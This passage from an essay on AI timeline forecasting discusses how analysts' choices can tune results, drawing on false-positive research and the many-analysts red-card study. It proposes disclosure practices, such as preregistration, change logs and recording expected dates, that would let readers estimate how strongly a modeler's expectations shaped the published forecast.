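- whether to drop one of three experimental conditions

Each choice alone raised the false positive rate to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 61%. In a real experiment, the three psychologists used the same kind of freedom to reach the false conclusion that listening to a Beatles song had made students almost a year and a half younger.

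The effects of modeling choices add up in timeline models as well. Suppose a model has four choices, each with two defensible settings that give dates three years apart. The 16 possible versions of the model then give dates spread over 12 years in steps of three. A modeler can get within a year and a half of any date in that range using only defensible settings.

Many researchers now preregister their studies by publishing their analysis plan before they see the results. A timeline modeler could similarly publish her anchors, weights, growth rates and ceilings before running the model, but she can often predict the result. Anyone who writes down a gap of 12 orders of magnitude and growth of 3.6x a year can calculate the forecast of 2042 in a few seconds. Preregistration is more useful for a complicated simulation, or for a rule about how to update on data that nobody has yet, such as METR's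 next measurements. It also preserves mistakes, since the bug in the *AI 2027* code would have been in the registered version, and the group would have had to depart from its plan to correct it.

Another remedy is to give the same problem to several teams. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts, the same records of professional soccer matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their estimates of the odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 11% lower than for lighter-skinned players to almost three times as high, with a median of 31% higher. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

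A reader of only one of those analyses could not have known how much the result depended on the analyst. The analysts' prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences, so results can vary widely even when analysts do not do much tuning toward the answer they expect.

For AI timelines, such a study could also measure tuning. Each team would record the date it expected, then build a model from the same data for the same milestone. Suppose one team expected 2035 and reports 2041, while another expected 2055 and reports 2049. Their expectations differ by 20 years and their results by eight, which suggests that k, the pull of an author's expectation on her result, is about 0.4. With many teams, the slope of a line fitted to reported dates against expected dates would give a better estimate. That estimate would probably still be somewhat too high, because a team that expects a late date may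 also sincerely believe that TAI needs more computation.

Several teams can still share a blind spot. In 2020, all of them might have relied on the same study of image classifiers.

### What a modeler could publish

Simmons and his co-authors mostly asked for disclosure. They wanted researchers to list every variable they had collected and every condition they had run, and to report what happens without their exclusions and adjustments. A timeline modeler working alone could do something similar by publishing:

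- the date she expected before she began, with a range
- her first full set of inputs, chosen before she ran the model, and the date it gave
- a log of every later change, with her reason and the date before and after, including changes she tried and reversed
- the inputs and result of every simulated run
- probabilities for measurements due within a year or two, especially where the early and late runs disagree, and the rule for grading them
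- any adjustment she makes to the model's output afterward

Suppose she expected 2050, her first run gave 2036, and she published 2045. Her changes moved the forecast nine of the 14 years from the first result to her expectation, so if every change was tuning, k is 0.64. A reader who finds in the log that four of those nine years came from fixing a clear bug can start from 2040 instead. The remaining changes moved the forecast five of the ten years left, so k falls to 0.5.

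The log also shows the direction of each change. If nine out of ten changes moved the date toward 2050, chance is a poor explanation, because ten coin tosses give nine or more heads only about 1% of the time. The changes could still be justified if 2050 was a well-founded expectation and the first run contained real mistakes, so the reader also has to check the reasons for them. Reversed changes are especially useful for this. A modeler who tried a faster growth rate, saw 2034 and went back to the old value should be able to say what was wrong with the faster rate other than the date it produced.

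The modeler could get around the log by experimenting before she starts it. A dated history of the code and spreadsheet would make this harder, and a colleague could keep her first set of inputs until the model is ready to run.
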